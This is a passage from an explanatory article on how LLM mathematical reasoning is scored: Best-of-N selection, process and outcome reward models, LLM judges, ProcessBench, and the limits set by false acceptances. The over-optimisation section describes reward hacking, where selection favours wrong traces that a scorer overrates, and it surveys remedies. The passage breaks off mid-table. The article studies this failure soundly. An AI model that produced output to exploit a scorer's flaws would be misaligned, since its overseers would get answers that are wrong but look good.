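# Best-of-N selection and LLM judges as ways to score model reasoning, and where they fail

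## What does it mean to score a model's reasoning?

A large language model (LLM) usually writes out a solution to a mathematics problem in steps before it gives an answer. Scoring that reasoning means giving a number or a verdict to the written solution, or to each step in it. One common method, best-of-N selection, samples N solutions to one problem and keeps the one with the highest score. Another, LLM-as-a-judge, has a language model mark the solution, usually with the whole solution in view. Both are much cheaper than human marking, but both sometimes select faulty solutions or rate them highly. Part of the reason is that people use the word "score" for different quantities, which can conflict for the same line of text.

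### Traces and steps

Researchers call the written solution a *trace* and the model that writes it the *generator*. A *scorer* is anything that gives a score to a trace or a step, whether it was trained or only prompted to do so. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trace as a sequence of steps on separate lines, with the final answer in the last one, and the field still uses the word in roughly this way.

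Here is a small problem. A 60-litre tank is a quarter full; how much water must someone add to fill it? A quarter of 60 is 15, so the answer is 45 litres. Suppose a generator writes this, trace A:

1. A quarter of 60 is 20.
2. 60 − 20 = 45, so the answer is 45.

And on another attempt, trace B:

1. A quarter of 60 is 20.
2. 4 × 20 = 80, so that is wrong, it is 15.
3. 60 − 15 = 45, so the answer is 45.

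Both traces end on the right number. Trace A gets there because two errors cancel. It gives a quarter of 60 as 20, when it is 15, and then gives 60 − 20 as 45, when it is 40. Trace B starts with the same error about a quarter of 60 and then corrects it.

Real traces are longer, and their steps are harder to separate. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning to save cost, lists four ways of splitting a trace: by token or sentence, at delimiters such as line breaks, at points set while the model generates, and by prompting a model to mark the boundaries. It finds no agreed definition of a step. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most work splits at every blank line, which fails when a generator uses single line breaks or hardly any. A language model that inserts the breaks may place them differently between runs or alter the text. The choice of splitting method can change a score.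 If the first two lines of trace B were in one paragraph, the slip and its repair would become a single step that ends on a true statement.

People score traces for several purposes, which require different things of the scorer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one their scorer ranked highest. For this purpose, the scorer only has to rank a solution with the right answer first. A search needs scores for unfinished traces. Beam search, which Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, keeps or drops partial solutions according to their scores. A teacher, or an engineer debugging a model, wants to know where the mistake is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds tool-using agents, where one bad intermediate step can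 do damage even if the final answer is right. When traces are used as training data, the model may imitate their mistakes. One recipe that Uesato and colleagues tested generates many traces per problem, throws out those with wrong final answers and trains on the rest. Trace A would pass that filter, and the model would learn from its arithmetic.

### What a score can measure

The final answer is the easiest thing to score. In GSM8K, the set of 8,500 school problems that Cobbe and colleagues released, every final answer is an integer, so a program can compare it with the answer key. Traces A and B both pass this check, which doesn't examine their steps. Uesato and colleagues therefore also measure the *trace error rate*, which is the share of problems with a correct final answer whose trace has at least one incorrect step. They point out that anyone with an answer key can throw out a wrong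 answer, while a wrong trace with a right answer is much harder to catch.

A score can instead measure whether a step is *valid*, meaning true and correctly inferred from the earlier steps. Both steps of trace A fail this test, as does step 1 of trace B, but the rest of trace B passes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends mechanical checks where they exist, such as recomputing the arithmetic. A calculator would be enough to check every line of the tank problem.

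Validity is harder to judge after the first mistake. Suppose trace A had gone on with "60 − 20 = 40". The subtraction is correct and the step follows from the one before it, yet 40 litres is not the answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats such cases as debatable and leaves the steps after the first error unlabelled. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels *prefixes* (the problem plus the steps so far) instead of single steps, and once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix counts as wrong too. This rule is simple, but it counts trace B as wrong through the last line, even though the second step exposes the error and the third is correct.

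Then there is the forecast: how likely is the solution to end in the right answer, given the steps so far? *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t}),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_{\le t}$ the first $t$ steps. Nobody can observe $q_t$ directly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model finish each partial solution eight times. Their soft label is the fraction of the eight completions that reach the right answer. Their hard label is "correct" if even one does.

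Suppose six of the eight completions that follow "a quarter of 60 is 20" continue to the answer 40, and two correct the error, as trace B does. The soft label is then 2/8, or 0.25, and the hard label is "correct", even though the statement is false. Conversely, a valid opening step in an Olympiad problem may score zero because the model completing the solution can't finish it. The forecast depends on which model completes the solution, even though the step's correctness is independent of it.

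### Outcome models, process models and judges

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a model trained to give a whole trace a single score. Cobbe and colleagues built an early one, which they called a verifier. They fine-tuned a generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. They acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as trace A does, and are still labelled correct. An ORM may still learn to judge more than the final answer. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels they had trained it on, though they caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

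A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a trace. People can supply the labels. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's trace, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. They then counted every step before it as correct and every step from there on as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared this kind of process supervision with outcome supervision, and researchers still train on its dataset of human step labels, PRM800K. Labels can also come from sampled completions, as in *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which needs no human annotators. But a PRM trained on those labels learns to forecast whether the trace will reach the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues would call that a value model and reserve "PRM" for a model that scores whether the current step is correct, though Gadetsky and colleagues note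 that the literature uses "PRM" in both senses. Both kinds normally compute a step's score only from the problem and the steps up to and including that one. Step 1 of trace A and step 1 of trace B therefore get the same score, because the two traces are identical up to that point.

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade, compare or find errors in text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the procedure as a formula in which the material is joined to a context, usually a prompt template, and the model's output is taken as the evaluation. That output may be a number on a scale, a yes or no, a preference between two candidates or a choice from several options. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the method for evaluating chatbots and reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of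 the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That figure does not carry over to reasoning traces, because preference between chat replies is a much less strict criterion than the validity of a derivation. Reasoning is usually scored by *whole-solution judging*, in which the judge is given every step. *Prefix-only judging* leaves out everything after the step under review, so the repair in step 2 of trace B cannot affect the verdict on step 1, as it can when the judge is given the whole trace.

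### First-error location and its benchmarks

To test whether a scorer can tell good steps from bad, researchers mostly use *first-error location*, in which the scorer names the earliest wrong step in a trace or says there is none. This avoids the dispute over what "correct" means after a mistake. Read literally, the task has the same answer for both tank traces, step 1, despite the repair in trace B.

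The standard test is ProcessBench, which has 3,400 cases, 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from three harder problem sets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-source generators wrote the solutions. Because the generators placed line breaks so unevenly, Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide every solution into logically complete steps. Within each problem set, they drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

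Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution, using reference solutions. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The process discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark favours cases that experts can agree on and may miss some of the hardest.

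The headline metric, F1, combines two accuracies. One is the share of faulty traces in which the scorer names exactly the right step; flagging a later step earns nothing. The other is the share of fault-free traces that the scorer passes as free of error. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot a_{\text{faulty}} \cdot a_{\text{fault-free}}}{a_{\text{faulty}} + a_{\text{fault-free}}}$$

On the OlympiadBench part, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found the first error in 45.8% of 661 faulty traces and passed 58.4% of 339 fault-free ones. F1 here is the harmonic mean of those two percentages, rather than of precision and recall, which gives 2 × 45.8 × 58.4 / 104.2, or about 51.3. The published F1 is 51.4. The difference is due to rounding, since the percentages fit 303 and 198 traces, and the exact fractions give 51.4.

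The metric is F1 rather than the ordinary average because a scorer could get a respectable average by never finding fault. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct rarely found fault on the same problems, scoring 99.1% on fault-free traces and 2.1% on faulty ones. Its ordinary average is 50.6, nearly level with GPT-4o, but its F1 is 4.1. Researchers still use F1 in this form, for instance in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026).

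ProcessBench also shows that the difference between a valid step and a promising one matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions with two sets of labels. The average F1 was 40.1 with labels from sampled completions and 46.5 with labels from an LLM judge that checked each step. Only the labels differed, so the comparison is fairly clean. A PRM trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples reached 56.5, but its training problems and solutions were also different, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

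*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a finer-grained test with 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. GPT-4o created most of it by inserting errors into correct PRM800K solutions. The test covers nine kinds of weakness, grouped under simplicity (such as redundant steps), soundness, and sensitivity (such as missing conditions). Its metric, PRMScore, builds on an F1 score for detecting wrong steps.

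### Two uses of "Best-of-N"

Best-of-N usually means sampling several solutions to a problem, scoring each one and keeping the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues do this with eight responses, and Gadetsky and colleagues define the term the same way. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a prompting strategy with N = 8 in which a judge scores the steps of a trace while seeing the entire trace. The paper does not state how eight outputs become one score, and the strategy does not involve choosing among eight candidate solutions. When its tables show another method ahead of "BoN", they are comparing two ways of presenting a trace to a judge, so the result is not evidence against sampling eight solutions and keeping the best.

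## How does Best-of-N selection work, and how much does it gain?

Best-of-N selection takes three steps:

1. Sample N traces for the problem from the generator, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Give each trace a single score.
3. Return the trace with the highest score and discard the rest.

Best-of-N doesn't change the generator. It requires N − 1 extra traces and N scorings, and scoring with a trained PRM is fast. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on cleaning up noisy step labels, reports that its 7-billion-parameter PRMs scored 44 traces per second on four GPUs. A prompted judge of the same size scored 10.8 per second, and one that reasons at length before its verdict scored 0.5.

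Cobbe and colleagues used Best-of-N selection on school mathematics in 2021, with a verifier that scored whole solutions. Two years later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* used it with a verifier that scored each step, so the step scores had to be combined into one score for the trace.

### The ceiling and the baseline

Selection cannot return a right answer that nobody sampled. The ceiling is therefore *pass@N*, the share of problems for which at least one of the N traces ends in the right answer. If each trace for a problem is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

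$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and N = 8 this gives 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

The formula holds for a single problem but overestimates pass@N when applied to a benchmark average. Zhang and colleagues measured 57.4% accuracy for single answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, averaged over seven benchmarks. Putting 0.574 into the formula gives a pass@8 of 99.9%, but the measured figure was 72.8%. The estimate is too high because problems differ in difficulty, and extra samples add little on those the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

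The baseline is *majority vote*, which samples N traces and returns the most common final answer, with no scorer. Suppose that of eight traces for the tank problem, four end in 40, three in 45 and one in 15. Majority vote returns 40, which is wrong. The problem still counts as solved under pass@8, because the correct answer, 45, is in the pool. Best-of-8 gets it right if any of the three traces that end in 45 has the highest score. A random scorer would succeed three times in eight, no better than a single sample.

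Now suppose that five of the eight traces had answered 45. Majority vote would correctly choose 45 regardless of the scores, but Best-of-8 could still fail if one wrong trace had an inflated score, because it considers only which trace scored highest. But voting only works when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, so it can't help choose among eight proofs.

One can combine the two by adding the scores of all traces that share an answer and returning the answer with the largest total. If the four traces ending in 40 scored 0.3 each and the three ending in 45 scored 0.8 each, 45 would win by 2.4 to 1.2. When Ding and colleagues tried this using each trace's lowest step score as its score, it improved on plain Best-of-8 by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

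### From step scores to a trace score

An ORM's score is ready to use, but a PRM's step scores need an aggregation rule to combine them. The common rules are the product of the step scores, the minimum and the last score. They can disagree completely, as in this invented example:

| Trace | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.95, 0.75, 0.95 | **0.68** | 0.75 | 0.95 |
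| D | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.52 | **0.85** | 0.85 |
| E | 0.40, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.40 | **0.99** |

The product favours trace C partly because it is short. Every step that scores below 1 lowers the product, so ten steps at 0.95 come to 0.60 and twenty come to 0.36. The minimum depends only on the weakest step. The last score reflects earlier steps only to the extent that they affected how the PRM scored the final one.

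Zhang and colleagues argue that the right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, then by the chain rule their product is the probability that the whole trace is valid. Taking the minimum score is a cruder version of the same idea.

PRMs trained on sampled completions, however, forecast at each step the probability that the final answer will be right. Multiplying these forecasts makes no sense, because they all concern the same event. Suppose the forecasts for one trace on a hard problem are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and those for another are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. By the end, the first trace is certain to be right and the second has even odds. Yet the product ranks the second higher (0.125 against 0.12), and so does the minimum (0.5 against 0.2). The last score ranks the first higher, because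 the final forecast is based on the whole solution.

Zhang and colleagues report that the last score did clearly better for PRMs trained on sampled completions, and that the product or minimum did better for those trained on judge or human labels. Their detailed results support the part about human labels. With traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K averaged 65.6% with the minimum, 64.9% with the product and 64.7% with the last score.

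The claim about sampled completions has weaker support. In the same results, the last score comes first for only one of the four PRMs trained on labels from sampled completions. Without one benchmark, the multiple-choice MMLU STEM, it would lead for three of the four, though for one of those by less than a tenth of a point. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the product beats the last score on average for all four. Ding and colleagues, who also trained on sampled completions, found that the minimum beat the last score with their larger dataset, 70.1% to 68.9%, but the last score was ahead by 0.2 points with their smaller one.

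The labels may explain some of this. A step gets a hard label of "correct" if even one completion from it succeeds, so a PRM trained on hard labels gives low scores mainly to steps from which the solution is very unlikely to recover. A low minimum step score is therefore a reasonable warning sign. Testing the rules on held-out problems before choosing one is worthwhile for a PRM trained this way.

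A PRM can also be built so that the last score is the natural choice. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a model to predict two things about each step: the probability $\alpha_t$ that it breaks reasoning that was sound so far, and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs reasoning that was not. The score $g_t$ is the probability that no error is outstanding after step $t$. It starts at $g_0 = 1$ and follows

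$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

Trace B of the tank problem shows the effect, with made-up probabilities. Its false first step has $\alpha_1 = 0.9$, so $g_1 = 0.1$. The correction has $\alpha_2 = 0.05$ and $\beta_2 = 0.8$, which raises the score to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.82. The last step, with $\alpha_3 = 0.02$ and $\beta_3 = 0.3$, brings it to about 0.85. Gan and colleagues use this last score. Taking the minimum instead would give the trace 0.1 because of an error that the second step corrects.

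### Estimating accuracy from a larger pool

One run of Best-of-N per problem gives a noisy result, since a different draw of N traces might have had a different winner. It is better to sample a larger pool of M traces once, score them all, and average over every possible subset of size N. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, a study of reward models for images and text, do this with pools of 64 answers. They credit the method to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering model that browses the web. If $r_i$ is the score of trace $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when its answer is right and 0 otherwise, the estimate for one problem is

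$$\hat{A}_N = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{N}} \sum_{|S|=N} c_{\,\arg\max_{i \in S} r_i}.$$

The sum runs over all subsets $S$ of N traces from the pool. For M = 64 and N = 8 there are about 4.4 billion of them, but sorting removes the need to list them. Rank the traces from lowest score to highest. Barring ties, the trace at rank $i$ wins exactly those subsets in which the other N − 1 members all come from the $i-1$ traces below it. Hence

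$$\hat{A}_N = \sum_{i=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\; c_{(i)},$$

where $c_{(i)}$ is the correctness of the trace at rank $i$.

With a pool of four traces and N = 2, the weights from the bottom rank up are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the traces ranked second and fourth from the bottom are right, the estimated Best-of-2 accuracy is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6, or 67%. The same pool also gives pass@N, which is $1 - \binom{M-k}{N}/\binom{M}{N}$ when $k$ of the M traces are right. Here, pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%.

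The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated pools, because each subset is a fair draw of N traces. But the subsets overlap heavily, so billions of them provide far less information than billions of separate runs. When N equals M, there is only one subset and the advantage disappears.

### Measured gains

Zhang and colleagues sampled eight traces per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to OlympiadBench. Majority voting averaged 66.2%. Best-of-8 selection with their own PRMs, which ranked each trace by the product of its step scores, averaged 67.6% with the 7-billion-parameter PRM and 69.3% with the 72-billion-parameter one. A perfect selector would have scored 74.7%, so the larger PRM closed a little over a third of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. A 72-billion-parameter ORM scored nearly as high, at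 68.9%.

The nine other PRMs in that comparison averaged between 61.6% and 64.9%. All of them did worse than simply counting answers.

That result depends a good deal on the choice of benchmarks. The PRM trained on PRM800K trails majority vote by 1.3 points across the seven benchmarks, and most of the deficit comes from Minerva Math and MMLU STEM. Ding and colleagues tested it on four of the other five (GSM8K, MATH, College Math and OlympiadBench), using fresh samples and scoring each solution by its lowest step score. It beat majority vote there, 69.3% to 68.7%. In Zhang and colleagues' results, it is almost level with majority vote on those four benchmarks.

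Prompted judges can also select traces. Zhang and colleagues had two models mark each step right or wrong and kept the trace with the highest share of correct steps. This gave 65.3% and 65.5%, both below majority vote. When the same judges compared traces in pairs, in a knockout tournament of seven matches, they reached 67.6% and 66.6%.

The strength of the generator matters as much as the scorer. The table below gives accuracy in percent. Each result uses a PRM trained for that study, so these are favourable cases. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* used MATH-500, a set of 500 held-out MATH problems, and the other rows are averages over several benchmarks.

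| Study | Generator | N | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Gain | pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 8 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 3.1 | 74.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 8 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 0.5 | 77.5 |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 53.2 | 57.2 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 8 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 75.7 |
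| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 64 | 22.8 | 35.4 | 12.6 | – |
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 | 63.2 | 67.8 | 4.6 | – |
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64 | 70.6 | 71.4 | 0.8 | – |

Within each study, the gain over voting shrinks as the generator improves, probably because a scorer has trouble catching the mistakes of a generator about as capable as itself. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the drop, since voting with the 72-billion-parameter generator scored 7.3 points below the ceiling and the PRM gained only half a point over voting. The 7-billion-parameter PRM beat voting on traces from the small generator but scored slightly below it on traces from the large one, 69.9% to 70.2%.

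In 2026, Gan and colleagues reported a seemingly larger gain. On the same 500 problems, averaged over six generators and values of N from 8 to 128, their PRM raised accuracy from 64.4% for a single sample to 74.4%. The 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues reached 74.1% in the same test, so the new method improved selection only slightly. Gan and colleagues did not report majority-vote accuracy, and voting alone might have produced much of the ten-point gain. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, majority voting over 64 traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised accuracy from 44.6% to 63.2% without a scorer.

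There is little evidence from outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Ding and colleagues got 39.4% with Best-of-8 and 37.3% with majority vote, a difference of about four questions.

The gap between sampling a correct answer and selecting it is clearest on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. For 15 problems, at least one trace had the right answer. Majority vote selected the right answer for 5 of those 15, the 72-billion-parameter PRM for 7, and the ORM for 11.

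## Why does Best-of-N pick wrong solutions, even with a scorer that looks accurate?

A scorer can judge most traces correctly and still lead Best-of-N to pick a wrong one about half the time. The chance of picking a right trace depends on what share of the highly rated traces are right. When few traces are right to begin with, even a modest error rate can fill the highly rated group with wrong ones.

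### The ceiling set by false acceptances

We start with a scorer that only accepts or rejects each trace. A share $p$ of the traces for a problem end in the right answer, whether or not their steps are sound. The scorer accepts these traces at rate $t$ and the rest at rate $f$. Best-of-N returns one of the accepted traces at random, and fails if there are none.

Suppose 20% of traces are right ($p = 0.2$), and the scorer accepts 90% of right traces ($t = 0.9$) and 20% of wrong ones ($f = 0.2$). Out of 100 traces, it accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 16 of the 80 wrong ones. The scorer is correct on 82 of the 100 traces, but a randomly chosen accepted trace has only an 18 in 34 chance of being right, or 53%. Larger samples make the scorer more likely to accept at least one trace, but they can't raise that 53%, because they add right and wrong traces to the accepted group in the same proportion.

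Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the accuracy as the product of these two parts:

$$A_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pt + (1-p)f.$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the scorer accepts a given trace. As N grows, the bracket tends to 1 and the accuracy tends to $pt/(pt+(1-p)f)$. In the example:

| N | Right answer in the pool (pass@N) | Right answer selected |
|---|---|---|
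| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 43% |
| 8 | 83% | 51% |
| 16 | 97% | 53% |
| 64 | 100% | 53% |

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds:

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

The scorer multiplies the generator's odds of being right by $t/f$, which is 4.5 here. Accepting every right trace would raise the ceiling on accuracy only from 53% to 56%, while halving the false acceptances would raise it to 69%. On a harder problem with $p = 0.05$, the same scorer has a ceiling of 19%, even though 64 samples would include a right answer 96% of the time.

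Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. Iyengar analysed public verdicts from eight LLM judges on MATH-500 solutions written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so a judge's approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.8.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Extra judge calls raise the ceiling only when they increase $t/f$. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate by a relative 2.6% for right answers and 5.2% for wrong ones, and accuracy hardly changed. But on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points at N = 64.

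*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same kind of ceiling in programming. The scorer was a small set of unit tests, and a larger set decided whether a program was really correct. Among the programs that passed the small set, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some weak models could therefore never match a single sample from GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free sampling. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is less likely to be correct.

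Iyengar measured a different rate on the same kind of data, the share of wrong programs that pass. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch, so both $p$ and $f$ rise. It is also consistent with the gain over majority vote shrinking as generators improve.

### Over-optimisation

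Most scorers give a graded score, and Best-of-N picks the trace with the highest one. At large N, its accuracy depends on what share of the very highest-scoring traces are correct. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all the traces the scorer would accept. Iyengar also tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. Picking the highest-scoring answer gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when selecting by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, which was lower than the accuracy with a single judge call.

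With a graded score, a larger N can also make accuracy fall. Suppose that 20% of traces are right and that the scorer ranks every right trace above every wrong one, with a single exception: 1% of all traces are wrong but get the highest scores of all. Perhaps they have some surface feature that the scorer overrates. Given a random right trace and a random wrong one, this scorer prefers the right one 98.75% of the time. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample contains at least one right trace and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

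$$0.99^N - 0.79^N.$$

The chance of picking a correct solution rises from 20% at N = 1 to 77% at N = 8 and peaks at 83% at N = 14. It then falls to 53% at N = 64 and 8% at N = 256. Someone who watches only the scores will not notice this drop, because the winning score never goes down as N grows.

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring trace, which is more likely than most to have a score that is too high. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

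Whether accuracy falls depends on the top end of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of traces at score percentile $u$, where 1 is the top. If quality means having the right answer, the accuracy of Best-of-N is

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The weight $N u^{N-1}$ is the density of the winner's percentile, and it concentrates near 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A fault in that top 1% would barely change a benchmark result that averages over the whole range. The formula also implies that accuracy can fall as N grows only if $Q$ decreases somewhere.

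Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an independent random error. Gui and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are:

- With Gaussian errors, quality keeps improving with N. Very large errors are so rare that an extreme score is better explained by high quality.
- With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, quality levels off above that of a single sample.
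- With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually returns to that of a single sample, because an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error.

If the errors are largest on the worst traces, even Gaussian errors can make Best-of-N worse than choosing at random.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the scorer's average error on selected traces without assuming a particular kind of error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on traces sampled from the generator. Best-of-N makes any one trace at most N times as likely as it was before selection, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected traces is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. An error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could become 0.2 at N = 16 and 0.5 at N = 100. The loss from not having sampled a good trace shrinks roughly as 1/N, so the best N balances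 the two. The bound describes the worst case, but Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss does grow at about this rate.

Experiments disagree on whether accuracy falls as N grows. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell with a reward model called OASST. Khalaf and colleagues also saw declines with very small scorers (44 million parameters) trained on labels with 25% noise. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring responses were worse than average in only six combinations, all involving programming. One of these reward models did best at N = 2. For three others, any selection was worse than taking a single sample, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at N = 32. In a separate test on MATH-500 and GSM8K, with four reward models and N up to 256, they found no statistically supported decline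 when the scorer had both question and answer. For mathematics with a decent reward model, accuracy seems more likely to stall well below pass@N than to fall, but a pool of 256 traces can't rule out a decline at larger N.

### Distance from the generator

Papers on Best-of-N often quote a formula for how far selection moves the output away from the generator's usual behaviour. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely selection makes the traces it returns. If no two traces tie, the density of the winner's percentile gives it directly:

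$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.20 at N = 8, 3.17 at N = 64 and 4.55 at N = 256. When a generator has only a few distinct outputs, the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps growing.

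The bound holds for any scorer, so it can't guarantee quality. In the example with the overrated traces, the bound is only 4.55 at N = 256, but accuracy has dropped to 8%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability under the generator and on the number of draws. An overrated trace with a probability of 1% has an 8% chance of appearing in eight draws and a 92% chance in 256. However, Best-of-N can only return solutions that the generator could write.

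### Softer selection and earlier stopping

The simplest remedy is a smaller N. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses traces with known scores and true quality to find the N at which true quality peaks. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on N using half of their data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using N = 32, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across the 65 combinations and 9.2 points across the six bad ones.

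Another approach keeps N the same but doesn't always pick the highest-scoring trace. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a method that picks one of the N traces at random, favouring those with higher scores. Trace $i$, with score $r_i$, is picked with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. A $\lambda$ of zero ignores the scores, and a very large one gives ordinary Best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which the scorer was wrong about only the top 5% of responses. From about N = 50, soft selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ had about 10% higher true reward than ordinary Best-of-N. In Gui and colleagues' comparison, a soft rule based on ranks did about as well as the limit on N.

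Huang and colleagues separated the strictness of selection from the number of samples. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts traces at random with a probability that rises with the score, and a second parameter limits how strongly it can favour any trace. They prove that, with this parameter fixed, performance stays at or above a minimum level however large N becomes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism, on the idea that scorers go wrong on responses unlike their training data. It reports that performance improves steadily with N, whereas with ordinary Best-of-N it rises and then falls.

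These more complicated methods may be unnecessary if N is well chosen. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that ordinary Best-of-N with a tuned N is optimal when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons. They also point out that, by Huang and colleagues' analysis, it is optimal when a response is either right or wrong, as in most reasoning tasks. However, tuning N requires problems with known answers, and the best value may differ between problems. All of these remedies only limit the harm when the scorer gives its highest scores to wrong solutions, without improving its ranking.

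### Agreement over a whole dataset

People usually check a scorer by correlating its scores with trusted ones over a whole dataset. Best-of-N never compares traces from different problems, though, and agreement about which problems are hard can make that correlation high. Here is an invented example with two traces for each of three problems:

| Problem | Trace 1: true quality | Trace 1: score | Trace 2: true quality | Trace 2: score | Selected |
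|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Trace 2 |
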